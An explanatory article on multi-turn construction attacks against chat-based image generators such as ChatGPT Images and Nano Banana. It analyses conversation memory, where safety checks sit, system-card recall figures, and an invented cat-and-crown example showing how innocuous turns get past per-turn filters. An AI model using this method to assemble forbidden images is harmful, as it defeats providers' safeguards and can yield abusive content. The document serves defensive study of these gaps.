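# Building a blocked image step by step: multi-turn attacks on chat-based image generators

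## How a chat-based image generator remembers a conversation

A chat-based image generator, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, makes and edits pictures in response to messages in a conversation. The user describes a picture, looks at the result and asks for changes. Each provider has a content policy, its written rules on which images the service must not make, and runs automatic checks to enforce it. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a system to produce what these safeguards are meant to prevent. Multi-turn construction is a jailbreak in which the user reaches a forbidden image through a series of requests that each fall within the rules. It depends on the service carrying material over from one request to the next, and services differ in what they carry over.

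### One request and one edit

Suppose a user asks for a penguin on an ice floe. The service checks the request, passes it to an image model, checks the picture and shows it to the user. The user then writes "give it a yellow scarf". Nothing in that message identifies "it" as the penguin in the earlier picture. The service can carry out the request only because it kept something from the first exchange: the user's message, the picture, and perhaps the line of text that came with it.

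A turn is one user message and the system's reply. The session context is everything the system keeps from earlier turns and uses in the current one. The software around the model stores this material and gives it to the model again with each new message. The model itself does not change between messages.

To add the scarf, the software can write a new description (a penguin on an ice floe, wearing a yellow scarf) and have the image model redraw the whole scene, in which case the new penguin may face the other way. It can also send the first picture with the instruction, so that the model alters the neck and leaves the rest alone. OpenAI's guide for developers describes a setting that can force a new image or force an edit; by default, the model selects one or the other. Forcing an edit when the conversation contains no picture returns an error.

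### A separate image model, or one model for both

When OpenAI first built image-making into ChatGPT with its DALL·E 3 model, the chat model read the conversation and wrote a text prompt, which DALL·E 3 turned into a picture. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how image models of this type generally start from random noise and remove it step by step, with the text prompt steering each step. Only the chat model therefore kept track of the conversation, and anything it left out of the prompt could not affect the picture.

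It is less clear how much of the conversation reached DALL·E 3. Zhao and colleagues write in one place that ChatGPT forwards the entire history to the image model, and in another that it summarizes the history and uses the summary as the final prompt. The image model receives only text in both accounts, but a summary may drop details that the full history would keep.

Prompt rewriting continued after DALL·E 3. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a developer asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, without making clear which animal is wearing the scarf. The chat model's revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a heartwarming style. The image model therefore receives a more specific prompt than the developer wrote, including details the developer didn't ask for.

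The second design is native image generation, in which the chat model makes the picture itself. OpenAI introduced it to ChatGPT in March 2025 with GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) contrasts it with the DALL·E 3 series and describes image generation as embedded "deep in the architecture" of the model. According to the addendum, the model can also take images as input and transform them. It can therefore use a picture from an earlier turn to make the next one without first describing that picture in words.

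Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-R2*, a study of multi-turn editing, give this arrangement a compact formal description. Write *Y* for an image and *T* for an instruction. At turn *t* the model works from the whole interleaved history,

*s*ₜ = (*Y*₀, *T*₀, *Y*₁, *T*₁, …, *Y*ₜ, *T*ₜ),

and produces the next image, *Y*ₜ₊₁. The software appends that image and the user's next instruction to the list, and the cycle repeats. If *Y*₀ is the penguin and *T*₀ the request for a scarf, then *Y*₁ is the penguin in its scarf, and every later edit starts from a history that contains it.

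An image generator that keeps the whole conversation may still use some parts of it poorly. Ye and colleagues identify two problems in long sessions. In long-context dilution, a few short instructions have less influence because the history is mostly image data. They measured an image generator's internal attention to each instruction and found that attention to early turns dropped markedly as editing went on. In state contamination, a mistake in one picture carries over into all the pictures built on it. Their test set contains 720 three-turn sessions. Some set a condition for the whole session, such as requiring every added object to be red, and others use a word like "its" that makes sense only in light of an earlier turn. In one session they illustrate, BAGEL, an openly available model, breaks a session-wide condition at every turn.

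Their remedy adds a written step to the native design. Before each edit, their modified version of BAGEL reads the full history and writes an expanded instruction that includes the conditions still in force. The image-making part then works from that instruction. The reported gains over plain BAGEL are 15% and 18% on a measure of compliance with session-wide conditions. However, these results come from short, three-turn conversations and one model family.

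GPT-4o's image generator has had several successors. OpenAI released the same technology to developers as gpt-image-1 in April 2025, followed by gpt-image-1.5 that December and later Images 2.0, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Versions 2.5 and 2.6 came out in September and November 2026, and OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 in October. Google's equivalent is the Nano Banana series, which Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes as "built on Gemini", the company's general-purpose model. Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, dates the original to August 2025, a Pro version to November and the second generation to February 2026. Nano Banana 2.1, which replaced the second generation, runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash and accepts up to 14 reference images at once, according to Finance.ua's *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений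 Nano Banana 2.1* (in Russian).

The two designs have since become harder to tell apart. In OpenAI's current developer tools, a chat model rewrites the prompt and calls a separately named image model, as in the older DALL·E 3 design. But this image model can also accept and edit pictures from the conversation, which the native design made possible. ChatGPT itself may be built differently. Knowing whether the parts exchange only words or also earlier pictures is more useful for working out what a safety check could catch than knowing whether a system is called "native."

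### Transcript, summary and retrieval

Zhao and colleagues sort the memory mechanisms in commercial use into three types, with names taken from the software libraries that supply them.

A buffer memory is the full transcript. The system stores every exchange in a list, labels each entry by speaker, and joins the whole list into one prompt for each new request. This preserves the exact wording, but it also keeps outdated instructions. If the user changed a yellow scarf to green, then to striped, then back to yellow, all four versions are in the prompt, and the model has to work out which one still applies. Zhao and colleagues note that the relevant part becomes harder to pick out as the conversation grows.

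With a summary memory, a language model condenses the conversation after each exchange, and the image model receives the summary. The prompt stays short and reads as a single description of the current picture, but it can lose fine detail. A scarf "with a frayed left end" may become "a yellow scarf", and if the system keeps only the summary, later turns cannot recover the frayed end. Zhao and colleagues attribute this type of memory to DALL·E 3 in the more specific of their two accounts.

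The third type, a vector-store retriever, converts each past entry into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for entries with similar meanings. When a new request arrives, the system finds the stored entries that match it most closely and passes on only those. This suits long conversations that switch between subjects, because a request about the penguin retrieves the penguin turns and leaves out an unrelated poster. But the search may miss an early instruction to keep everything in watercolour, because that instruction has little in common with "add a fishing boat". Zhao and colleagues also point out that a system of this type may combine the turns as vectors and never as text, so there may be no sentence that describes the combined request.

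All three types were developed for text conversations. In a system that also passes earlier pictures forward, the latest picture serves as another form of memory. It records the combined result of all edits so far, but not the order or wording of the user's requests.

Zhao and colleagues built a simulated chat generator, VisionFlow, which stores a request in memory only after both the request and the resulting picture have passed the checks, and otherwise discards it. A commercial service could instead keep its refusals in the session context, where a later check might use them.

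### Chat products and programming interfaces

Developers use the same models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. According to Zhao and colleagues, these APIs lack the memory that the chat products have. They give three reasons. First, APIs are stateless by design, meaning that the server handles each request without reference to earlier ones. Second, chat products compete on how smoothly a conversation runs. Third, API customers pay by the amount of text processed, while chat subscribers pay a flat fee that covers extras such as memory. The researchers could not study how memory goes wrong through an interface without it, so they built VisionFlow to fill the gap.

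By late 2026, developer APIs as well as chat products can keep track of a conversation. OpenAI recommends its Image API for generating or editing a single image from one prompt, and its Responses API for conversational editing, where a request can refer to a previous response by an identifier or include earlier images directly. Google's Interactions API, which the company recommends for all new projects, keeps the conversation on Google's servers unless the developer turns storage off.

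A stateless service can still receive a conversation's history. The developer's program, rather than the server, can store the conversation and resend all of it with each request, which Google documents as one of two ordinary ways to build a conversation. Even a request to edit a single image carries some history if earlier edits produced that image. The penguin's scarf, for example, is in the picture whether or not the server has any record of the request for it.

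As of late 2026, OpenAI's Image API is still stateless but some other APIs are not, so the claim that APIs are stateless is too broad. Researchers can now test multi-turn behaviour through official APIs without a simulator. Whether the results also apply to the consumer apps depends on whether the apps and the APIs run the same checks.

### Longer edits, saved pictures and more users

Recent product releases have targeted the weaknesses that Ye and colleagues measured. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that earlier changes would more often survive later ones, that each edit would build on the work already done, and that image quality would not decline over a long conversation. Users can also pin a comment to a spot on the picture, so an instruction may be a few words and a location. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found in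 early testing that the new version did much better at keeping people and pets recognisable, which gives OpenAI's claims some outside support.

Images 2.6, released on 4 November 2026, extended memory beyond a single conversation. Users can save a reference image of a character, person or object and use it in later conversations, the technology news site CIOL (2026) reports. Previously, they had to start afresh or upload the picture again in each new conversation. CIOL describes the feature as saving the picture, which does not contain the turns that produced it. A check limited to the current conversation would therefore cover the finished image but not those earlier turns. CIOL also cautions that complex edits and repeated generations have yet to prove reliable in everyday work.

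OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports usage of 4 billion images a week, compared with the more than 3 billion the company reported two months earlier. The count covers ChatGPT, the programming interface and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. It does not separate first attempts from edits, so the number of images made through multi-turn editing must be smaller. Across all 4 billion images, a check that failed on one image in a million would fail about 4,000 times a week.

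### Multi-turn construction and the assumed attacker

Suppose a provider's content policy forbade pictures of penguins in scarves. This invented, harmless rule would make the conversation about the ice floe a case of multi-turn construction. The user asks first for a penguin and then for a scarf, and the policy allows each request on its own. Together they produce a picture that the service should have refused if the user had asked for it outright.

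Each message in the penguin conversation means what it appears to mean, and the forbidden content comes from combining them. In the older kind of attack on image generators, the attacker instead disguises the whole forbidden request inside a single message. The definition doesn't refer to motive. Someone who wanted a penguin and only afterwards thought of a scarf would have typed the same two messages as someone who set out to break the rule, and any defence has to deal with both.

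Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary user with an ordinary account. The attacker has what security researchers call black-box access, meaning they can converse with the service over many turns but cannot see its safety checks, type of memory or image model. Each request returns either a picture or a notice that generation has failed. The notice is the same whether the system stopped the request at the start or blocked the finished picture, so the attacker cannot tell which check caused it. The researchers also cap the number of requests, as earlier research did, and allow the attacker to use freely available language software.

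These assumptions require only ordinary access to the product, with no stolen model, inside knowledge or special permissions. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026) reports that Images 2.6 is open to every ChatGPT subscription tier.

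## What each safety check can see

A chat-based image generator may run several automatic checks between receiving a request and showing the finished picture, and each uses different information. One may receive only the user's words, another only the picture. A per-turn check judges one message or image without the earlier turns, while a conversation-level monitor judges the current turn together with the earlier ones. Under the invented rule against penguins in scarves, a per-turn check that receives only "give it a yellow scarf" has no basis for blocking it, but a conversation-level monitor could connect "it" with the penguin.

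Outsiders learn about these checks mainly from system cards, documents in which a developer describes a model's safeguards and the tests it ran on them. OpenAI's cards for GPT-4o's image generator, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give enough detail to follow a request from the first check to the last. They describe what each check decides, but not whether the live checks receive earlier turns.

### Refusal before image generation

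In OpenAI's March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generator, the chat model is the first safety check. OpenAI trained it to refuse requests that break the content policy, and when it refuses, the image generator never starts. The chat model can see earlier turns, but the addendum mentions only refusals "based on the user's prompt" and does not explain how much earlier messages can affect the decision.

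OpenAI measured what the chat model's refusals add to the later checks. It recruited outside red teamers (people who deliberately try to defeat a system's safeguards), allowed them to use jailbreaks, and turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It ran the test twice, first with only the later checks on and then with the refusals as well. Adding the refusals cut unsafe output by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but more than doubled the false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked), from 5.9% to 14.4%.

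The increase in false positives varied with the material. For erotic content in the red teamers' test, the refusals raised the false-positive rate only from 8.8% to 11.6%. They had little effect on written prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, where wrongful refusals rose from 0.4% to 0.7% and unsafe output fell from 7.1% to 6.8%. Surprisingly, this realistic set produced more unsafe output than the adversarial sets.

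Some of the red teamers' conversations may have had several turns, and the synthetic conversations that OpenAI generated for a second test may have too. OpenAI does not break down the results by number of turns, so readers cannot tell from them whether the chat model refuses less reliably when a user splits a request across turns.

The later cards describe this first stage differently. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), safety classifiers, which sort material into categories such as permitted and forbidden, evaluate the request before it goes to the image model. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, policy checks by a large language model replace the classifiers. Both cards describe the material under review only as "the request". In the penguin conversation, that could mean the last message or everything the user has asked for so far, and the two readings would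 lead to different decisions.

### Input checks on text and pictures

An input check examines the request, and any image supplied with it, before generation. For Images 2.0, OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, which it trained to apply its content policies. The model checks all the text and images sent to the image generation tool and stops the process if it finds a violation in any of them.

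The text this check receives therefore depends on what the chat model passes on. If the model rewrites "give it a yellow scarf" as a description of the whole scene, the text check receives the complete forbidden request in one sentence, even without access to earlier turns. If the model instead forwards the user's five words with the previous picture, the text alone is harmless. The cards do not specify which wording the checks receive in ChatGPT.

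The simplest way to check an uploaded picture is to compare it with known images. According to the March 2025 addendum, OpenAI compares every upload with known child sexual abuse material, using a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn. It rejects confirmed matches, reports them and bans the account. Matching recognises only pictures that are already in a database, so OpenAI also runs classifiers that assess what a picture shows. In November 2026 it released a new classifier that gives each image a risk score. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, in the company's early internal tests, the classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while identifying about as many abusive images as before.

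A classifier's errors also depend on where the developer sets the boundary. For the GPT-4o generator, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploads by whether they contain a photorealistic adult, a photorealistic child or no photorealistic person. It set the classifier to label borderline cases as children, so that the stricter rules would apply. In a test on close to 4,000 images, recall (the share of true cases that a check catches) was 97% for children and 77.6% for adults. The trade-off was that about one in five of the images labelled as showing a child did not show one.

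### Judging the picture and the instruction together

If a service checks the picture of the bare penguin and the instruction to add a scarf separately, both pass. OpenAI's Images 2.5 card adds a safeguard for this case, "combined analysis of input images and prompts" to identify malicious edits. Such a check can catch the penguin's scarf without the transcript, because it can work out what the edit would produce from the previous picture and the new instruction. This closes the simplest two-turn route if the service sends the previous picture as an input.

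A check on the finished picture could also catch the scarf, but only after the model had drawn it. Joint analysis of the original picture and the instruction matters more when a rule concerns the change itself. If a rule forbade taking scarves off penguins, the finished picture would show an ordinary bare penguin with no sign of the missing scarf, but the original picture and the instruction together would reveal that it had been removed.

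Joint analysis still covers only the inputs it is given. These don't include what the user said earlier about the purpose of the edits, or anything the user placed in a separate picture. It is also unclear how thoroughly OpenAI applies the method. The card mentions it in the overview of the safeguards but not in the detailed description, where generation stops if "any input violates policy". That wording could mean that the inputs are judged together or separately. OpenAI gives no recall or false-positive rate for joint analysis alone.

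### The output check

An output check examines the finished image before the user sees it. This helps against multi-turn construction because the order and wording of the requests don't affect the check. If the final image shows a penguin in a scarf, the check examines the complete violation, whether the user asked for it in one message or ten.

Some rules depend on more than the picture. OpenAI's March 2025 policies allow hateful symbols in critical, educational or otherwise neutral contexts, and generally allow violence in artistic or fictional ones. A history teacher might explain the purpose of a poster in the first turn and ask for the final version in the fifth. If the output check receives only the poster, it has to infer that purpose from the image and may block a permitted one. The cards do not specify whether this check also receives the user's prompt or the earlier turns.

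A check on each still frame can miss a violation in an animated image. ChatGPT gained animated images with Images 2.6, and Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report on the accompanying system card, explains that a violation may lie in the motion or the order of the frames. OpenAI added controls for animations, some stricter than those for still pictures, but acknowledges that violations involving motion remain hard to detect.

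For biological risks, OpenAI applies an additional policy at both the input and output stages. It asked a bioweapons expert to assess images from Images 2.0, and the expert judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI then tested its monitor on 772 images in this risk category and reports results comparable to those of its text safeguards, but doesn't give the figures. It also reviews conversations afterward for biological misuse and can suspend accounts. That review is the only safeguard in the Images 2.0 card that OpenAI describes as covering conversations.

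The table shows how a request moves through OpenAI's checks. "Undisclosed" means that OpenAI's descriptions of the check leave the answer unclear.

| Check | What it receives | What it decides | Does it receive earlier turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-model refusal (March 2025) | The user's prompt, read by a model that has the conversation | Whether to start the image generator | Available to the chat model; effect on refusals undisclosed |
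| Policy check before the image model (Images 2.0 and 2.5) | "The request" | Whether to refuse or pass it on | Undisclosed |
| Input check on text | All text sent to the image tool | Whether to block generation | Undisclosed; a rewritten prompt may carry earlier content |
| Input check on pictures | All images sent to the image tool; in Images 2.5, also analysed with the prompt | Whether to block generation | Undisclosed; an earlier picture may be among the inputs |
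| Output check | The finished image | Whether to show it | Undisclosed; the image carries the surviving results of earlier edits |

### How much the checks caught in Images 2.0

OpenAI tested the Images 2.0 safeguards with 3,112 prompts it wrote to elicit forbidden images. An automated grader judged each resulting picture ten times, and OpenAI took the consensus. It then measured how many of the violating pictures the image check would have caught, and how many the prompt check would have caught from the request. OpenAI ran the test in instant mode and again in thinking mode, where the system reasons about a request and can search the web before drawing.

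| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violating images caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the prompt check alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
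| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Harmless or caught, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The image check did better than the prompt check in both modes, but in instant mode the prompt check caught 60 violating images that the image check had missed. This can happen when the evidence of a violation is in the prompt. OpenAI's rule against imitating living artists, for example, depends on a name that appears in the request and may not appear in the picture.

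How much two checks achieve together depends on whether they fail on the same cases. In instant mode the image check missed 12.7% of the violating images and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If the misses were independent, the share that both missed would be

0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9%, which is about 20 of the 685 images. In fact 27 got past both, or 3.9%. The counts show where the extra images come from. Among the pictures that the image check caught, the prompt check caught 78%. Among those that the image check missed, it caught only 69%. Some cases were apparently hard for both, perhaps because neither the wording nor the picture made the violation obvious. The gap amounts to seven images, though, and a chi-squared test, a standard test of whether two outcomes are related, puts it right at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In thinking mode the same calculation predicts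 12.0% against an actual 12.5%, so there the misses were close to independent.

The 99.1% figure includes images that were harmless to begin with. These made up 2,427 of the 3,112 images in instant mode, even though the prompts aimed at forbidden content. The checks caught 96.1% of the remaining 685. That recall depends on the grader, because any violating image it labeled harmless could not count as a miss. OpenAI also stresses that the prompts do not represent ordinary traffic, and the card reports no false-positive rate, so the share of harmless requests blocked at this recall is unknown.

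### Refusing a request and steering it

A service can respond to a forbidden request without refusing it. If a penguin in a scarf were forbidden, the service could draw the penguin without the scarf. OpenAI calls its training method for this "safe completions" and, in its account of GPT-5, credits the method with substantially higher overall helpfulness. The model looks for an acceptable answer even when the request as worded is not acceptable, rather than mainly deciding whether to refuse.

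Steering may alter the picture a user gets from a permitted request, so the user has to ask again. A test that counts only refusals would not record this as an error.

OpenAI trained the model behind thinking mode with safe completions, which explains why only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, against 22.0% in instant mode. Recall was also lower in thinking mode. OpenAI does not give a specific reason, but a likely one is that the model steers the easily caught requests to safe images, so the checks are left with harder cases. Suppose a model draws 20 images that break the rules, 16 of them blatantly and 4 in ways that are hard to spot. The checks catch all the blatant ones and 2 of the others, a recall of 90%. If the model then learns to steer the 16 blatant requests to safe images, only the 4 hard cases remain. The same checks still catch 2 of them, so recall drops to 50%, even though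 the same number of forbidden images gets through.

The card's figures fit this explanation. The prompt check's recall fell the most, from 77.2% to 47.8%, as one would expect if the model had already deflected the requests that were easiest to recognize from their wording. Thinking mode could also add material that isn't in the prompt, such as web search results, which a prompt check could not examine. OpenAI's figures don't separate the two effects.

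Thinking mode drew far fewer forbidden images than instant mode, but images that broke the rules and would have reached the user despite both checks made up almost the same share of all attempts, 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in instant mode. OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once because the first run produced so few violating images, so a few difficult prompts may account for a large part of the 58 misses.

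### The results for Images 2.5 and 2.6

For Images 2.5, OpenAI switched from reporting recall for each check to sorting every test prompt by outcome, which could be a safe image, a block, or an unsafe image that the checks would have let through. It tested the model's two versions, Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts. The share of prompts with the unsafe outcome was 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0.

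Those improvements may be due to chance. OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where two systems had different outcomes, and found no statistically significant difference in unsafe images, either overall or in any single category. The statistically significant changes were in the other two outcomes. Safe images rose from 75.2% to 77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare, while blocks fell. More prompts therefore produced a permitted image, either because the system steered them toward one or because the model didn't draw the requested content. These figures don't isolate the effect of the new joint analysis.

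The safeguards work differently from one subject to another. For sexual content, Sunburst produced a safe image for only 10.4% of the prompts, and the checks blocked 89.1%. For political content, 90.4% of the prompts ended in a safe image and 9.2% in a block. A failure of the output check would therefore matter much more for sexual content. Prompts about wrongdoing, violent or otherwise, had the highest unsafe share, at 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, both slightly worse than the 2.45% for Images 2.0. Some categories are too small to support a comparison. In extremism, the unsafe share fell from 2.56% to zero, but these percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which case the improvement is a single image.

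OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for Images 2.6. According to Arab 48, the company reports in that card a test with 3,077 difficult prompts, in which 1.72% of Sunburst's outputs (roughly 53 images) and 2.14% of Flare's (roughly 66) were violations that the safeguards failed to stop. Both rates are higher than those in the Images 2.5 card, but OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference between the new versions and their predecessors.

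Rates can be compared safely only within a card, so differences between cards are a poor guide to progress. In the April card, 0.87% of instant-mode images from Images 2.0 escaped both checks. In the September card, the unsafe share for Images 2.0 is 1.64%, almost twice as high. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have differed between the two tests, and OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy.

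Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the Images 2.5 card gives a separate result for multi-turn requests, and Arab 48's account of the Images 2.6 card does not mention one. The omission is notable for Images 2.5 because OpenAI promoted its ability to build each edit on the last. In the launch post, OpenAI summarises the safeguards as "checks on prompts and images". The rates of 1.09% and 1.41% therefore do not show how often the same safeguards would miss an image that a user built over ten turns.

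### Google, ByteDance and xAI

*A Safety Report*, an independent evaluation of several leading models, tested the image generators Nano Banana Pro, from Google, and Seedream 4.5, from ByteDance, on the T2ISafety benchmark. Nano Banana Pro's outputs were safe in 52% of cases and Seedream's in 40%, and both models did badly on violent and disturbing content. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's, which come from different prompts and a different grader.

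The two models also failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tends to alter a prompt to make the picture safer, a behavior described in the evaluation as "implicit sanitization". Seedream relied on blocking, and when a prompt got past its filters, the result was often extreme. A model that alters prompts this way still has some protection after a filter fails, which a model that depends on blocking may lack. Outside tests like these can show that a picture was milder than the request, but they are less able to show which part of the system made it milder, or whether that part used earlier turns.

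xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, made a public commitment in January 2026 after Grok had let users create sexually explicit images of women and minors. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026) reports that the company said it was taking measures to stop users from creating photos of people in minimal clothing. That describes the result xAI wanted. It does not reveal whether the company would enforce it on the request, the uploaded photograph or the finished picture, and those choices determine what an edit spread over several turns would have to get past.

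## Why permitted steps can add up to a forbidden image

A per-turn check can judge every message correctly while the conversation still ends in a forbidden image. One reason is the order in which a service checks the user's messages and joins them together. Zhao and colleagues write that order as a formula:

*I* = F_out(M(Mem(F_in(*Q*))))

The steps run from the innermost bracket outwards. *Q* is the series of requests the user has made so far, *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ᵣ, where *r* is the current turn number. F_in is the input check. Mem is the memory, which joins the requests that passed the check into one prompt. M is the image model, F_out is the output check, and *I* is the image that reaches the user.

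Taken alone, the formula could mean that the input check receives all of *Q* at once. The researchers' description of VisionFlow, their simulated generator, rules this out. VisionFlow screens each new request by itself and only then combines it with the stored history. A more explicit version would be

*I* = F_out(M(Mem(F_in(*q*₁), F_in(*q*₂), …, F_in(*q*ᵣ)))).

The input check therefore never receives the combined prompt that the image model uses. If the two inner steps were swapped, giving F_in(Mem(*Q*)), the check would apply to the whole request.

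Zhao and colleagues say that text filters typically inspect only the current turn, mainly because vector-based memory may never write out the combined request as text. But full transcripts and summaries are text, and VisionFlow used a transcript in most of the experiments. In those cases a text filter could have checked the combined prompt, so checking each turn before combining them was a design choice. A provider can also check both before and after combining.

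### A cat, a crown and a threshold

Suppose a content policy forbids pictures of a cat wearing a crown. It allows cats and crowns, even in the same picture, as long as the crown is not on the cat. A user asks for a tabby cat on a velvet cushion, then for a gold crown on the table beside it. The third message is "now put that on its head", which names neither the cat nor the crown.

Suppose also that each check scores its material from 0 to 1 for how strongly it appears to break the rule, and blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. The scores below are made up.

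| Check | What it receives | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-turn check on text | The newest message | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Joint check | The previous picture and the newest message | – | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Conversation-level monitor | All messages so far | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Output check | The finished picture | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The per-turn text check gives its lowest score to the message that completes the violation. That score is reasonable given the text the check receives, because someone putting a hat on a snowman would write the same words. Blocking those words would also block a lot of ordinary editing.

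More training on single messages would not solve this, because the third message in the cat conversation contains nothing that the policy forbids. Some other failures of input checks are simple to fix. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023), a report on a competition to find prompts that produce unsafe images, describes a list of banned words that included "blood" but not "bleeding", which a developer can fix by adding the missing word.

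The other three checks should all block the third turn. The output check receives the image of the crowned cat. The joint check receives a picture with a cat and a crown, which makes it clear what "that" and "its" refer to. The conversation-level monitor can determine this from the earlier messages.

A service might keep a running total of the per-turn scores. Here the total is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35, still below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch this conversation, but it would also block any user who sent seven harmless messages scoring 0.05 each. Neither the individual scores nor their total shows how the messages fit together.

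### Permission for the parts and for the whole

The logical point is more general than image generation. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, state it for text. Let *P* be the set of permitted strings. A filter *f* leaves a string *x* alone if it belongs to *P* and otherwise replaces it with a permitted string, such as a refusal:

*f*(*x*) = *x* if *x* ∈ *P*, and *x*′ ∈ *P* otherwise.

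A perfect filter outputs only strings in *P*, but two of those strings may combine into one that is not in *P*. Ruling this out would require *P* to be closed under combination, meaning that any two permitted strings always make a permitted whole. The cat and the crown are a counterexample, so the policy lacks this property.

Search engines face a related problem. *Improving Query Safety at Pinterest* (2020) explains that the safety of a query is not simply the combined safety of its words. "Nude lipstick" is harmless although "nude" alone is not, while "moon rock bud" consists of innocent words but refers to marijuana. These phrases mean something that their separate words do not. In the cat conversation, the combined meaning is exactly what one would expect from the parts, but the combination is forbidden even though each part is permitted.

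Banning the parts would stop the violation, but a ban on crowns would also stop harmless pictures of kings. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that answer questions about pictures. It defines compositional harm as harm that arises when each part is benign but the pair is not. To build training examples, a teacher model searches for a question that seems ordinary alone but becomes harmful beside a particular image. Each accepted image then appears twice, once with the harmful question and a refusal, and once with a benign question and a normal answer. The second example is meant to teach the trained model to refuse the combination rather than the image.

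Zhao and colleagues offer a numerical version of the argument. Suppose a forbidden request has a total "malice" of MD, and the input check blocks any message above a threshold ω. If the user spreads the request evenly over *N* turns, each turn carries MD/*N*, which falls below the threshold whenever

*N* > MD/ω.

If an outright request for the crowned cat would score 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5, then MD/ω is 1.9 and two turns are enough. The researchers acknowledge that real requests do not divide evenly, but they argue that a user can in principle keep dividing a request without limit, so the assumption eventually holds.

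That reply is the weak part of the derivation because it assumes that a user can always cut a violation into smaller pieces. This works when a policy forbids a particular arrangement of permitted things, so the central argument applies most directly to such rules. If the policy banned crowns altogether, at least one turn would have to introduce the crown, and the user would have to disguise it. Zhao and colleagues find that some short phrases remain blocked after a request has been split, and their attack must then replace those phrases with other wording.

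If this account is right, splitting a request should help only where there is a check to get around. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test this. It turns each description of a forbidden picture into several kinds of request for the same picture, including a single text prompt and a series of edits over four turns.

| System | Harmful output from one text prompt | Harmful output from multi-turn editing |
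|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 53.9% |
| BAGEL (open) | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| OmniGen2 (open) | 55.8% | 17.4% |

The multi-turn route produced more harmful pictures with both commercial systems, which have safety filters, but fewer with all eight open models that could do both tasks, including the two shown here. Lee and colleagues say open models generate output whether or not the request is safe, so splitting the request gained nothing. Each extra edit also gave the model another chance to lose part of the intended picture. This last explanation is an inference, but the researchers do warn that a low rate of harmful output can reflect poor instruction-following rather than safety.

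The increases for the commercial systems are fairly modest. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues wrote the direct prompts to place the forbidden element in an ordinary-looking scene, so that simple filters would not refuse them outright. Blunter direct prompts would probably have failed more often, making the increases larger.

### Instructions that depend on earlier turns

The message "now put that on its head" passes the text check because its meaning depends on context the check doesn't have. Developers of image generators already work on this problem to get better pictures. *ChatUMM* (2026) constructs training conversations for an image-making chat model, and one step turns "Add a red hat" into "Add a red hat to the dog that is reading a book". It also puts unrelated turns between a subject and the request that refers back to it, so the model has to look further back to find the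 right subject.

*RS-Gen* (2026) does something similar at runtime. Its Image Router Agent first takes the new request, any supplied images and the conversation history, then returns an instruction with its references filled in, along with the relevant images. An input check placed after this step could therefore block "put the gold crown on the tabby cat's head".

Even with its references filled in, a rewritten instruction may leave out something a safety check needs, because it identifies what the edit will change but not always the rest of the scene. If the rule forbade crowned cats only on velvet cushions, an instruction to put a crown on the cat's head would still look harmless. Checking the service's wording instead of the user's also carries a risk. The agent in *RS-Gen* rephrases negative instructions because image models tend to follow them poorly, and any mistake in rephrasing would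 carry over into the safety decision.

### Judging the change instead of the result

Now suppose the picture shows the crown hanging in the air just above the cat, and the user writes "move the crown down two centimetres". This instruction is clear without any earlier message, and the change is tiny. A check for harm in the edit alone will let it through, but a check of the resulting picture will block it.

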